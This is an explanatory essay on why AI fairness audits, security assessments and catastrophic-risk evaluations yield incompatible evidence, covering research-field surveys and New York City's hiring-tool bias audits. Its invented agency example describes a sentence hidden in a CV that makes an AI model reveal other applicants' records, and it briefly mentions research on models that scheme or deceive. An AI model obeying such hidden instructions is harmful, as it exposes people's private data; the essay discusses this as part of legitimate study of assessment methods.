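# Why AI fairness, safety and security assessments produce evidence that does not fit together

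## Three ways of testing AI systems

Before an organisation releases, buys or approves an artificial intelligence system, it may commission tests of whether the system will do harm. Three kinds are common. A fairness audit assesses whether a system treats or affects groups of people differently, usually by comparing outcome rates. A cybersecurity assessment examines whether an attacker could make a system break its security rules. A catastrophic-risk evaluation is a test or argument about whether an AI model could cause or enable very large harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The specialists who do these tests have different training and different ideas of what counts as a finding, so anyone who has to act on all their results has no obvious way to combine them.

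In this invented example, a public agency wants an AI assistant that reads applications for a training programme, recommends whom to interview and answers caseworkers' questions. The agency asks three teams whether the assistant is acceptable. The fairness team sends a table of selection rates, which shows that the assistant recommended 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 42% from another. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.70. This is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law. The security team sends a working exploit, a sentence that an applicant can hide in a CV to make the assistant reveal other applicants' records. The safety team tested the assistant's underlying language model for skills that would help weapon-makers and hackers, and reports finding no dangerous capabilities.

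All of these findings can be correct at once. Fixing the CV trick would not change the selection rates, and the clean capability report is no reason for the agency to worry less about either problem. An official would be wrong to count two bad results against one good one, or to approve the purchase because the weapons result was good and weapons are the gravest matter on the list.

### What each field looks for

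Fairness auditors fear that a system will sort people unequally and repeat an old injustice at scale. They examine the decision process, from who applied to what the system recommended and what the staff then did. Many of their practices come from discrimination law, where unequal outcomes can start a case even if nobody intended them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the wider research field around these audits, AI ethics, to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. In practice, the field stands out for its attention to harm that has already happened. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers and found that ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety researchers mostly try to anticipate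 risks from what models can do.

Security assessors look for ways someone could attack a system on purpose. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines the security problem by an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can use. Its example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to catch accidental errors. The checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. The right test changes because someone is now trying to beat it, so security assessors examine a system together with an attacker. They write a threat model, which states who might attack, with what means and access, and to what end.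 Their methods come from adversarial testing, and their usual finding is a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works.

Catastrophic-risk evaluators worry about harm so large or irreversible that waiting for cases to count would be too dangerous. They usually examine a model, often before release and apart from any particular use. Part of their outlook comes from safety engineering. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points to commercial aviation, where designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie offers the figure only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable accident statistics and no settled list of ways to fail. Forecasting fills some of that gap. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists forecasting as one of four core sites of the AI safety community, alongside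 online community-building, research and prize competitions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, also draws on forecasting research to present scenarios for policymakers.

The word "safety" does not reliably indicate which of these tests somebody ran. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety as any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, which would include fairness audits, fits badly with how people in the field think and talk. Lin and colleagues count bias as a safety problem, giving the example of a medical system that keeps its data secure but is unsafe because it is biased. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy in 2025 but left both out in 2026, when it narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

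### Some terms for weighing evidence

An evidentiary norm is a community's shared rule about what supports a claim, how strongly, and who must prove it. One example is security researchers' expectation that a person who reports a serious flaw will show it working. Navaie uses the related term "epistemic norm" for a concrete standard for when researchers should accept, share or challenge a claim, such as the rule that others must be able to replicate a finding.

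Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce evidence or lose the argument. In nuclear power, that burden falls on a reactor's designers, not its critics. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers to show that large core meltdowns will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A quiz on virology facts, for example, may be a poor measure of whether a model could help a novice grow a virus. Concern about this is widespread, including among people who build technical tests. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, several of whom said that computational methods struggle to capture what harm to a person means in practice. One complained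 that "people have this obsession with a single metric" and called the usual scale from 0 to 100 arbitrary. Fairness audits can have the same problem, because a selection rate measures what share of a group was selected, and judging whether the selection was fair requires further argument.

A null result is a test in which the harmful behaviour looked for did not appear, like the capability report in the agency's file. How much it should reassure anyone depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose a harmless model would produce a null result 95 times in 100, and a dangerous model, tested in a hurry, would produce one 50 times in 100. The ratio is 1.9, so an official who started at even odds should end at only about two to one in favour of "harmless". If a more determined team would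 miss the danger only 5 times in 100, the ratio rises to 19. The two teams could report their results in the same words, even though they differ in elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most a model can do during a test.

The exploit provides a different kind of evidence. The attack could succeed only if the CV reader had the vulnerability, so one success makes it almost certain that the vulnerability exists. That success doesn't show how many other vulnerabilities there are or whether anyone will ever exploit this one.

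### Epistemic cultures

Competent people can adopt very different rules of evidence. The best-known account of how this happens comes from outside AI. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. Both groups call their work experimental, but they handle failure in nearly opposite ways.

The physicists were searching for the top quark, which nobody had yet found. One experiment at the CERN laboratory expected about 40 top-quark events among six million candidate signals that had passed a first selection. When such a search finds nothing, physicists publish a limit, a mass below which the particle is unlikely to exist. They can do this because years of studying their detector let them estimate how often it would detect the particle. In one analysis, Knorr Cetina counted up to nine of these efficiency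 estimates for identifying a single particle. In early 1991 the physicists also had about 45 rival descriptions of how matter is distributed inside the proton, and they used the spread between the resulting answers as a measure of their possible error.

When a reaction failed, molecular biologists changed the procedure and tried again without finding out why, and they kept whatever method worked. Knorr Cetina does not regard this as worse science. A faulty vector (a virus or loop of DNA that carries a gene into a cell) makes the wrong protein, and biologists have to rebuild the vector because no later calculation can correct the mistake. Each habit makes sense given the objects, equipment and other habits around it, so a laboratory that adopted one habit from physics would have to change much else too. She uses the term "epistemic culture" for this whole arrangement, the ways in which a field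 approaches the world and gets knowledge out of it. Her later article, *Culture in global knowledge societies* (2007), locates epistemic culture in the machinery by which people construct knowledge.

The same comparison applies to AI testing. A penetration tester varies the attack until one works, much like the biologist. An evaluator who finds no dangerous capability is like the physicist whose search found nothing. Like the physicist, the evaluator needs to estimate how often the test would miss something that is there. Without that estimate, nobody can use the result to set a limit on the capability.

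### Four meanings of "incompatible"

Someone who complains that the agency's results do not fit together could mean any of four things, and they have different remedies.

The three kinds of test may support different claims. The auditors' table concerns what happened to a population, the exploit concerns what can happen, and the capability report concerns what a model is able to do. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) distinguishes calling something insecure because a bad outcome will happen from calling it insecure because one can happen. Herley reports having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. A security assessor can conclude very little from that record, since the attack may not have happened yet, whereas a fairness auditor would treat fifteen years of equal selection rates as strong evidence. Better measurement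 will not remove this difference, because the two specialists are answering different questions.

The teams may also have examined different things. The capability team tested a model, while the agency is buying a model plus an upload form, a database of records and caseworkers who may not follow its advice. This difference looks easier to fix, since all the teams could in principle test the finished assistant, but in practice the gap is wide. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that only about 1% of AI safety papers study people.

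Fairness, security and safety assessments also place the burden of proof differently. In an American case about unequal outcomes, the person complaining must show the gap before the employer has to justify the practice. In security, the person who alleges a particular flaw demonstrates it, but the defender can never prove the system secure, because Herley says no observation would be enough. He concludes that the list of protective measures only grows, since new attacks can always justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. Navaie wants the burden in research on catastrophic AI risk to fall heavily on whoever claims that a system is safe, because the worst failures would be irreversible. Some companies have acted partly in that spirit. The *International AI Safety Report* records that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025, but still released them,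 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Legislators, regulators and buyers have to choose where the burden should lie, because data cannot settle it.

Finally, the results may have different judges. A court or a regulator can rule on a selection rate, and anyone with access to the assistant can rerun the CV trick and check the result. For catastrophic risk, the judge is often the company that built the model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then decides that its own precautions are sufficient. Outside checks are scarce in the research literature too. When Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping capable systems' goals compatible with human values, none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt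 to break its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and by his own interval the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even then, readers of most alignment papers would have to trust the authors. A company could improve all its tests without solving this problem, because that would not give an outsider the access and standing to disagree.

### Tendencies, not camps

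Many people work in more than one of these fields. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics by their keywords. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields. This measure is generous, since a single mixed paper is enough to count someone in both, and the study did not count security researchers separately. But about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, so the typical researcher seems to know the other field's vocabulary but write papers with people from their own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against the caricatures that arise in these conditions, for example that everyone in AI safety is devoted to the very long-term future, or that AI ethics amounts to checking algorithms for bias.

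## How the research fields differ in the evidence they publish

Co-authorship figures show who works with whom, but not what the papers offer as evidence. The largest source on that question is *Whose Safety?*. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, covering 2020 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability or general machine learning. In a second pass, a model dropped papers that treated ethics or safety as a side note, and recorded the methods and evidence in the remaining abstracts. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. One paper can count in several rows of the results:

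| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Analysis of a model's inner workings | 2.2% | 37.6% |
| Attacks on a system | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Systems already in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The most common evidence in both safety and ethics research is automated metrics, which are scores that a program computes, such as the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. The fields differ more in what they add to these scores. Safety researchers often add an analysis of the model's inner workings or an attack on the model. Ethics researchers are about nine times as likely as safety researchers to add data from participants, six times as likely to draw on a system already in use, and twelve times as likely to audit one. Even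 so, only about one in ten ethics papers includes participant data.

Ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups far more often than safety abstracts do (77.8% compared with 11.3%). The coding rules widen this gap because they exclude papers that mention only catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content". A safety paper about human extinction could therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to people.

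### How much the definitions decide

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of AI safety, modelled on the policies of companies that build the most capable systems. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Under their instructions, work on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of highly capable models. They acknowledge that research on race counts as ethics partly because of this rule, so they added three measures that do not depend on how a paper was classified, such as the vocabulary an abstract uses for racial harm.

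Those extra measures concern race, so they don't fix the same weakness in the table of evidence types. Under these rules, most bias audits of chatbots would go into the ethics column, however the auditors described their work. The row for attacks has a similar problem, because methods for training a model without exposing personal data count as ethics, while attacks that extract data from a large language model count as safety. Work on causing a privacy leak and work on preventing the same leak could therefore end up in different columns.

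How many papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers in their dataset to papers in Roytburg and Miller's, which covers many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro's screening put 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers under ethics, but only 27.3% of their safety papers under safety. Most of the remaining safety papers went to reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller had used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro coded evidence types only for papers that passed their ethics or safety screen, so recalculating their table for the broader field would require more coding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest definition of safety, work to reduce any harm from AI, even though it fits current usage badly. Under that definition, the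 table's ethics column would be part of its safety column.

The labels are a smaller worry. A second language model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first screen. The models agreed on 85% of decisions about whether ethics or safety was central enough to a paper, but the chance-corrected score was only 0.46, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements on the main labels and sided with the original label in 96. However, the published checks do not cover the labels for methods and evidence, which are the ones in the table.

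Reading only abstracts probably misses some human evidence too. Researchers usually mention a benchmark result in the abstract, but may leave a small set of interviews for the body of the paper. This would affect both columns and seems unlikely to explain a ninefold gap in participant data. The audit row is less reliable because its 0.4% share is about nine safety papers, so finding nine more would halve the ratio.

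### Where the catastrophic-risk evidence is

Only 28 papers in the safety column are mainly about the catastrophic risks that dominate public discussion. Of these, 14 are about scheming and deception by models, 11 about dangerous-capability evaluations, two about ways to control a model that may be working against its users, and one about biological risk. Three other subjects make up 72% of the column: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red teaming, or trying to make a system fail (422); and alignment training (398).

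Fairness audits are also scarce in the ethics column, where only 67 papers have algorithmic or bias audits as their main subject, compared with 949 about privacy. So the table compares the research fields that testers draw on, but gives little information about the tests that the agency in the invented example commissioned.

Silva and Oduro take the figure of 28 as a sign that AI safety research neglects the catastrophes it warns about. That may be partly right, but their collection leaves out preprints, workshops, journals and industry reports. Much of the evidence on catastrophic risk may be in those sources, particularly in reports from AI companies and government institutes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers to their own collection because new safety work often appears outside peer review. The finding that about 1% of safety papers study people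 therefore applies to conference papers and may not hold for company reports.

The history of the AI safety community helps to explain why so much of its work appears elsewhere. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a network that grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. Members met on web forums and in student groups, and many went on to jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. In 2022 they also gained a large funder, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but it dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year.

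A network like this could circulate and reward research without waiting for a conference to accept it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk got rid of academia's drawbacks this way, and perhaps some of its strengths. The article also notes that the breakthroughs behind GPT came from OpenAI in 2018, although a university could have afforded the computing at the time. Neither account shows that AI safety is more inward-looking than other fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the AI ethics community in similar depth, so their work provides no baseline for comparison.

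### Why researchers choose these methods

Bo and colleagues surveyed safety researchers to learn whether they think human evidence is weak or simply find it hard to get, because counts of papers cannot show this. The 93 respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical ones (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 in governance and 10 who work on normative questions about values. They rated how useful different methods were for addressing four risks. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

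For serious present-day risks, sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points higher on average. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and, across the whole sample, 0.33 points weaker for future risks. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers would favor human methods by only 0.09 points for a serious future risk, such as the survey's example of human extinction. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the preference weakens for future risks as much among technical researchers as among everyone else, but it fits the scarcity of human studies in the safety column.

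Researchers in every group, including technical researchers, said they would value doing more research with people than they currently do. They rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by lack of money. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another had to abandon a planned neuroscience study of people using AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Technical and governance researchers also reported more uncertainty about how to do human studies, rating this barrier 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers.

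One technical researcher in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants partly because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as women's work. Others doubted the quality of the evidence. A governance researcher described existing trials of people working with AI as "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Some interviewees favoured uplift trials, randomised experiments that measure how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. These trials involve people but produce a numerical result, so technical researchers can accept them without changing much about how they judge evidence.

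The interviewees often described the disagreement as one about methods. A sociotechnical researcher thought the goals of the safety and ethics communities were aligned, and a normative researcher said "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". Neither worked on the technical side, so their remarks are weak evidence of what technical safety researchers think. The survey is better evidence that the disagreement is about methods, because the groups largely agreed on how severe the four risks were but differed on how to study them.

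The sample probably makes relations between technical and sociotechnical researchers look friendlier than they are. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and people who agreed to an interview were likely to be interested in human research already. They suspect a sample with more sceptics would show a larger gap between the two groups. Even researchers who share the goal of preventing harm can disagree about whether careful interviews with ten users show anything. One sociotechnical interviewee thought such interviews could show a lot, and blamed an "obsession with scaling" for the difficulty of persuading others.

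### How far apart the researchers are

If AI safety and AI ethics shared most of their researchers, differences in method might fade as people carried techniques across. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, which suggests that this happens slowly. They selected their papers from 102,329 at twelve conferences, first by keyword and then with a language model that removed irrelevant matches. Of safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and of ethics researchers' collaborations, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. Both shares are lower than 83% because a collaboration between the fields is counted in each field's figure but only once in the combined figure.

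These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation includes only safety authors and ethics authors. This suggests it either leaves out authors with a mixed vocabulary or assigns each of them to a side. Mixed authors make up just over half of the network. If the calculation leaves them out, the 83% describes only the more specialised half, and the research community as a whole is less divided than that figure suggests.

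Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of them. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, that share fell to zero.

Their own comparison networks weaken this argument. In one, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, which erases any real divide but keeps every collaboration. The top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains. In another, they rewired the collaborations but kept each author's number of links the same, and the share was 38.3%. Removing 100 authors brought it to zero in both networks too. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from a few people in AI research having very many co-authors, and only a little of it from a gap between safety and ethics.

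The distances between authors also show only a modest separation between the fields. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so by this measure they are slightly farther from each other than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field and same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant. The preference for collaborators from one's own field is well supported, but there is much weaker support for the claim that the connection between the two fields depends on a handful of people.

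Ethics and safety researchers seem to be further apart in what they cite. 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want the fields to work together on shared problems.

*Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, argues that opinions on AI are too varied to divide into two camps. It starts from the dispute over a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some researchers who worked on harms from AI objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored damage the industry was already doing. The paper uses press articles, blogs and social media posts to document the stereotypes that grew up around each side, but it also points to widespread goodwill. It warns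 that sorting people into exclusive groups makes stereotyping easier and leaves fewer people willing to say in public that an opponent is right.

Some authors work across fields, and two research teams had trouble agreeing on which papers are safety papers. Both facts support Bristow and colleagues' case. But their case mainly concerns opinions and loyalties, which can vary widely among people who publish similar evidence. A safety researcher may care a great deal about discrimination and still publish only benchmark results, because they are cheap to produce and reviewers know how to judge them.

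One of their five recommendations is to test contested claims empirically where possible, since the answers can become common ground. This should work well when both sides accept the same test, for example when they disagree about how often a system makes a certain error, but it will work less well when they disagree about which test to use. A benchmark is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks only the people affected by a system can say whether it harmed them.

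### Security research is missing from the comparison

None of these studies measures security research as a field of its own. *Whose Safety?* covers ten conferences, none of which is a security conference. Roytburg and Miller included one on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which supplied 112 of their 6,442 papers, but they told their language model not to count protection against traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety. Bo and colleagues had no separate category for security researchers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divided their papers between ethics and safety.

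Roytburg and Miller count some security work as AI safety, because their safety keywords include "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's restrictions) and "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that a model will read). They would probably have counted a paper about the CV trick from the invented agency example as AI safety. The high share of attacks in the safety column may therefore partly reflect the habits of security researchers.

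The nearest thing to a separate count comes from a study of how security researchers discuss the ethics of their own work. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that 116, or 10%, involved human subjects. This is close to the figure for AI ethics and far above the one for AI safety, but the comparison is loose because the team went through the papers, not just the abstracts, and would have caught studies that an abstract leaves out.

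Sri Ramulu and colleagues also found that 257 papers, or 22%, mentioned disclosing a vulnerability, which usually means telling a product's maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it. Researchers who do this have normally found the flaw in something that people use. This is only weak evidence that security researchers work with real systems much more often than AI safety researchers do, because Sri Ramulu's team did not separate papers about AI from the rest or record how many of them demonstrated a working attack.

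## Fairness audits: comparing outcomes between groups

The best-known measure in fairness audits compares the rates at which different groups are selected. It comes from the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another. Auditors of AI hiring tools still largely use a format that federal agencies adopted in 1978.

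### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

Duke Power, an American electricity company, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements put Black applicants and employees at a disadvantage, and neither had much to do with job performance. Lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) because it read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991, as JURIST recounts in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

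In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact. Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant. So the rule mainly helps officials decide which employers to look at.

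*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes three steps in a disparate-impact lawsuit. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and isn't enough to complete it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that raw workforce statistics were not enough, and that the plaintiff had to identify the specific practice responsible for the gap.

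Courts also use tests of statistical significance, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. These tests and the four-fifths rule can give opposite results. If an employer hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, well under four-fifths, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance. If an employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, but the gap is about eleven times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even a gap that is certainly real may be too small to matter in law. Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* describes a split among federal appeals courts over whether a practice that causes a disparity of, for example, one percent can properly be challenged in a lawsuit.

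The legal meaning of these figures is now disputed at a more basic level. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026 and argued that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects without regard to their likely intent. On its reading, unequal outcomes should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest deliberate discrimination, and courts should presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related. In an earlier letter, the EEOC had put the burden on the employer and warned that one who offered no justification would probably lose. Selection rates, which can be a large part of a case under the EEOC's older reading, would serve only as evidence of the employer's motive under the new one.

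The opinion is the executive branch's position and has not changed the statute. Private and state-law claims remain available, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 Guidelines, according to National Law Review, though the EEOC says this would not affect how other agencies apply them.

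### How New York City defines the numbers

New York City requires employers that use AI hiring tools to report how selection rates compare between groups. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows employers to screen candidates with an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

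The rules implementing the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) define the selection rate as the share of people in a category whom the tool moves forward in the hiring process or gives a classification. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. Many tools score candidates and leave the cut-off to the employer. For those, the auditor instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

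Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, and the impact ratio for women is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84. Now suppose that another 20 people applied, that the tool selected none of them, and that nobody recorded their sex. The city's rules leave such people out of the calculation and require the auditor only to state how many there were. What they would have done to the result depends on who they were:

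| Sex of the 20 unrecorded applicants | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out, as the rules provide | 50.0% | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| All women | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0.70 |
| Ten men and ten women | 45.5% | 38.2% | 0.84 |
| All men | 41.7% | 42.0% | 1.01 |

If an employer posts the first row on its website, its published figures satisfy the four-fifths rule, but if the second row is accurate, the tool falls well below the threshold.

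The city's worked example has a similar weakness. It covers about 2,570 applicants and leaves out another 250 whose sex or race is unknown. Only one of its 23 impact ratios is below the 0.80 threshold, the 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that category, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because the category is well under 2% of the data, an auditor could lawfully have omitted it, which would have left no ratio below the threshold in the published summary.

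The law sets no standard for the results. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers need not take any specific action if an audit seems to show a disparate impact, although other discrimination laws still apply. The department does not require statistical significance. It also does not let auditors fill gaps in the data by using software to infer people's sex or race.

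The law also takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report the sex and race of their staff. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending that report. If it does, New York may have to define the categories itself.

### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one job position as one audit.

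In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because an audit can contain many ratios, and the ratio for a small category can fall below 0.8 by chance, as in the city's example. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown separately, such as one tool's results by race, 23% included a ratio below 0.8. None of these were breakdowns by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a ratio below 0.8, the tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed a less clear pattern.

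Missing data was the most widespread problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with missing information than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change a group's impact ratio. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, in an audit where *x* people have no recorded category. If all *x* belonged to the group and the tool had rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be *s* / (*a* + *x*). If the tool had selected them all, it would be (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*). Dividing each rate by that of the most selected group gives a lower and an upper bound for the impact ratio.

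For the women in the earlier example, *s* is 42, *a* is 100 and *x* is 20, so the rate lies between 0.35 and 0.52 and the ratio lies between 0.70 and 1.03. In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8.

This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that they were distributed like the applicants whose details were known, the figure fell to 28%. They doubt this assumption too, because they found little support for it in research on how employers collect demographic data. Both percentages measure how many of the published results could cross the threshold if the missing data were filled in, not how many tools discriminate. Even 28% is high for documents that employers cite as reassurance.

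Part of this uncertainty would be easy to remove, because a vendor knows whether its tool selected an applicant even when it does not know the applicant's sex. In the example, knowing that the tool rejected all 20 people lowers the highest possible selection rate for women from 52% to 42%. The law does not require auditors to publish selection rates for applicants of unknown category, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they do.

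Other problems concern whose data the auditors used. About 75% of the reports relied on historical data from real use of a tool. The law lets auditors pool this data across employers and kinds of job, so an employer may post an audit that includes little data from its own hiring, or none if it is using the tool for the first time. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seem to have shared some underlying results. Readers could rarely tell how much of a report described the employer that posted it.

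Pooling matters because employers use the same scores differently. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median, but an employer with a thousand applicants may interview only the top fifty. Two groups can be equally likely to score above the median while one is nearly absent from the top 5%. An auditor could therefore follow the city's formula exactly and miss the disparity in who gets interviewed.

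Another 16% of reports used test data, which means anything other than historical data. The law permits this when there is too little historical data, and the city has set no requirements for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another report, every group in the test data had the same selection rate. Figures like these may be arithmetically correct, but they seem unrelated to any actual applicant.

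Even so, some companies drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even in audits where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

### Null compliance

Most employers published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and adding reports that turned up when they wrote to employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

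The evidence doesn't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, for example because its output outweighs every other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their hiring, so two companies could use the same software and have different obligations because one says that its recruiters give the score less weight. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

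A missing report therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because employers without a tool post nothing and employers with an embarrassing audit have good reasons to do the same. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

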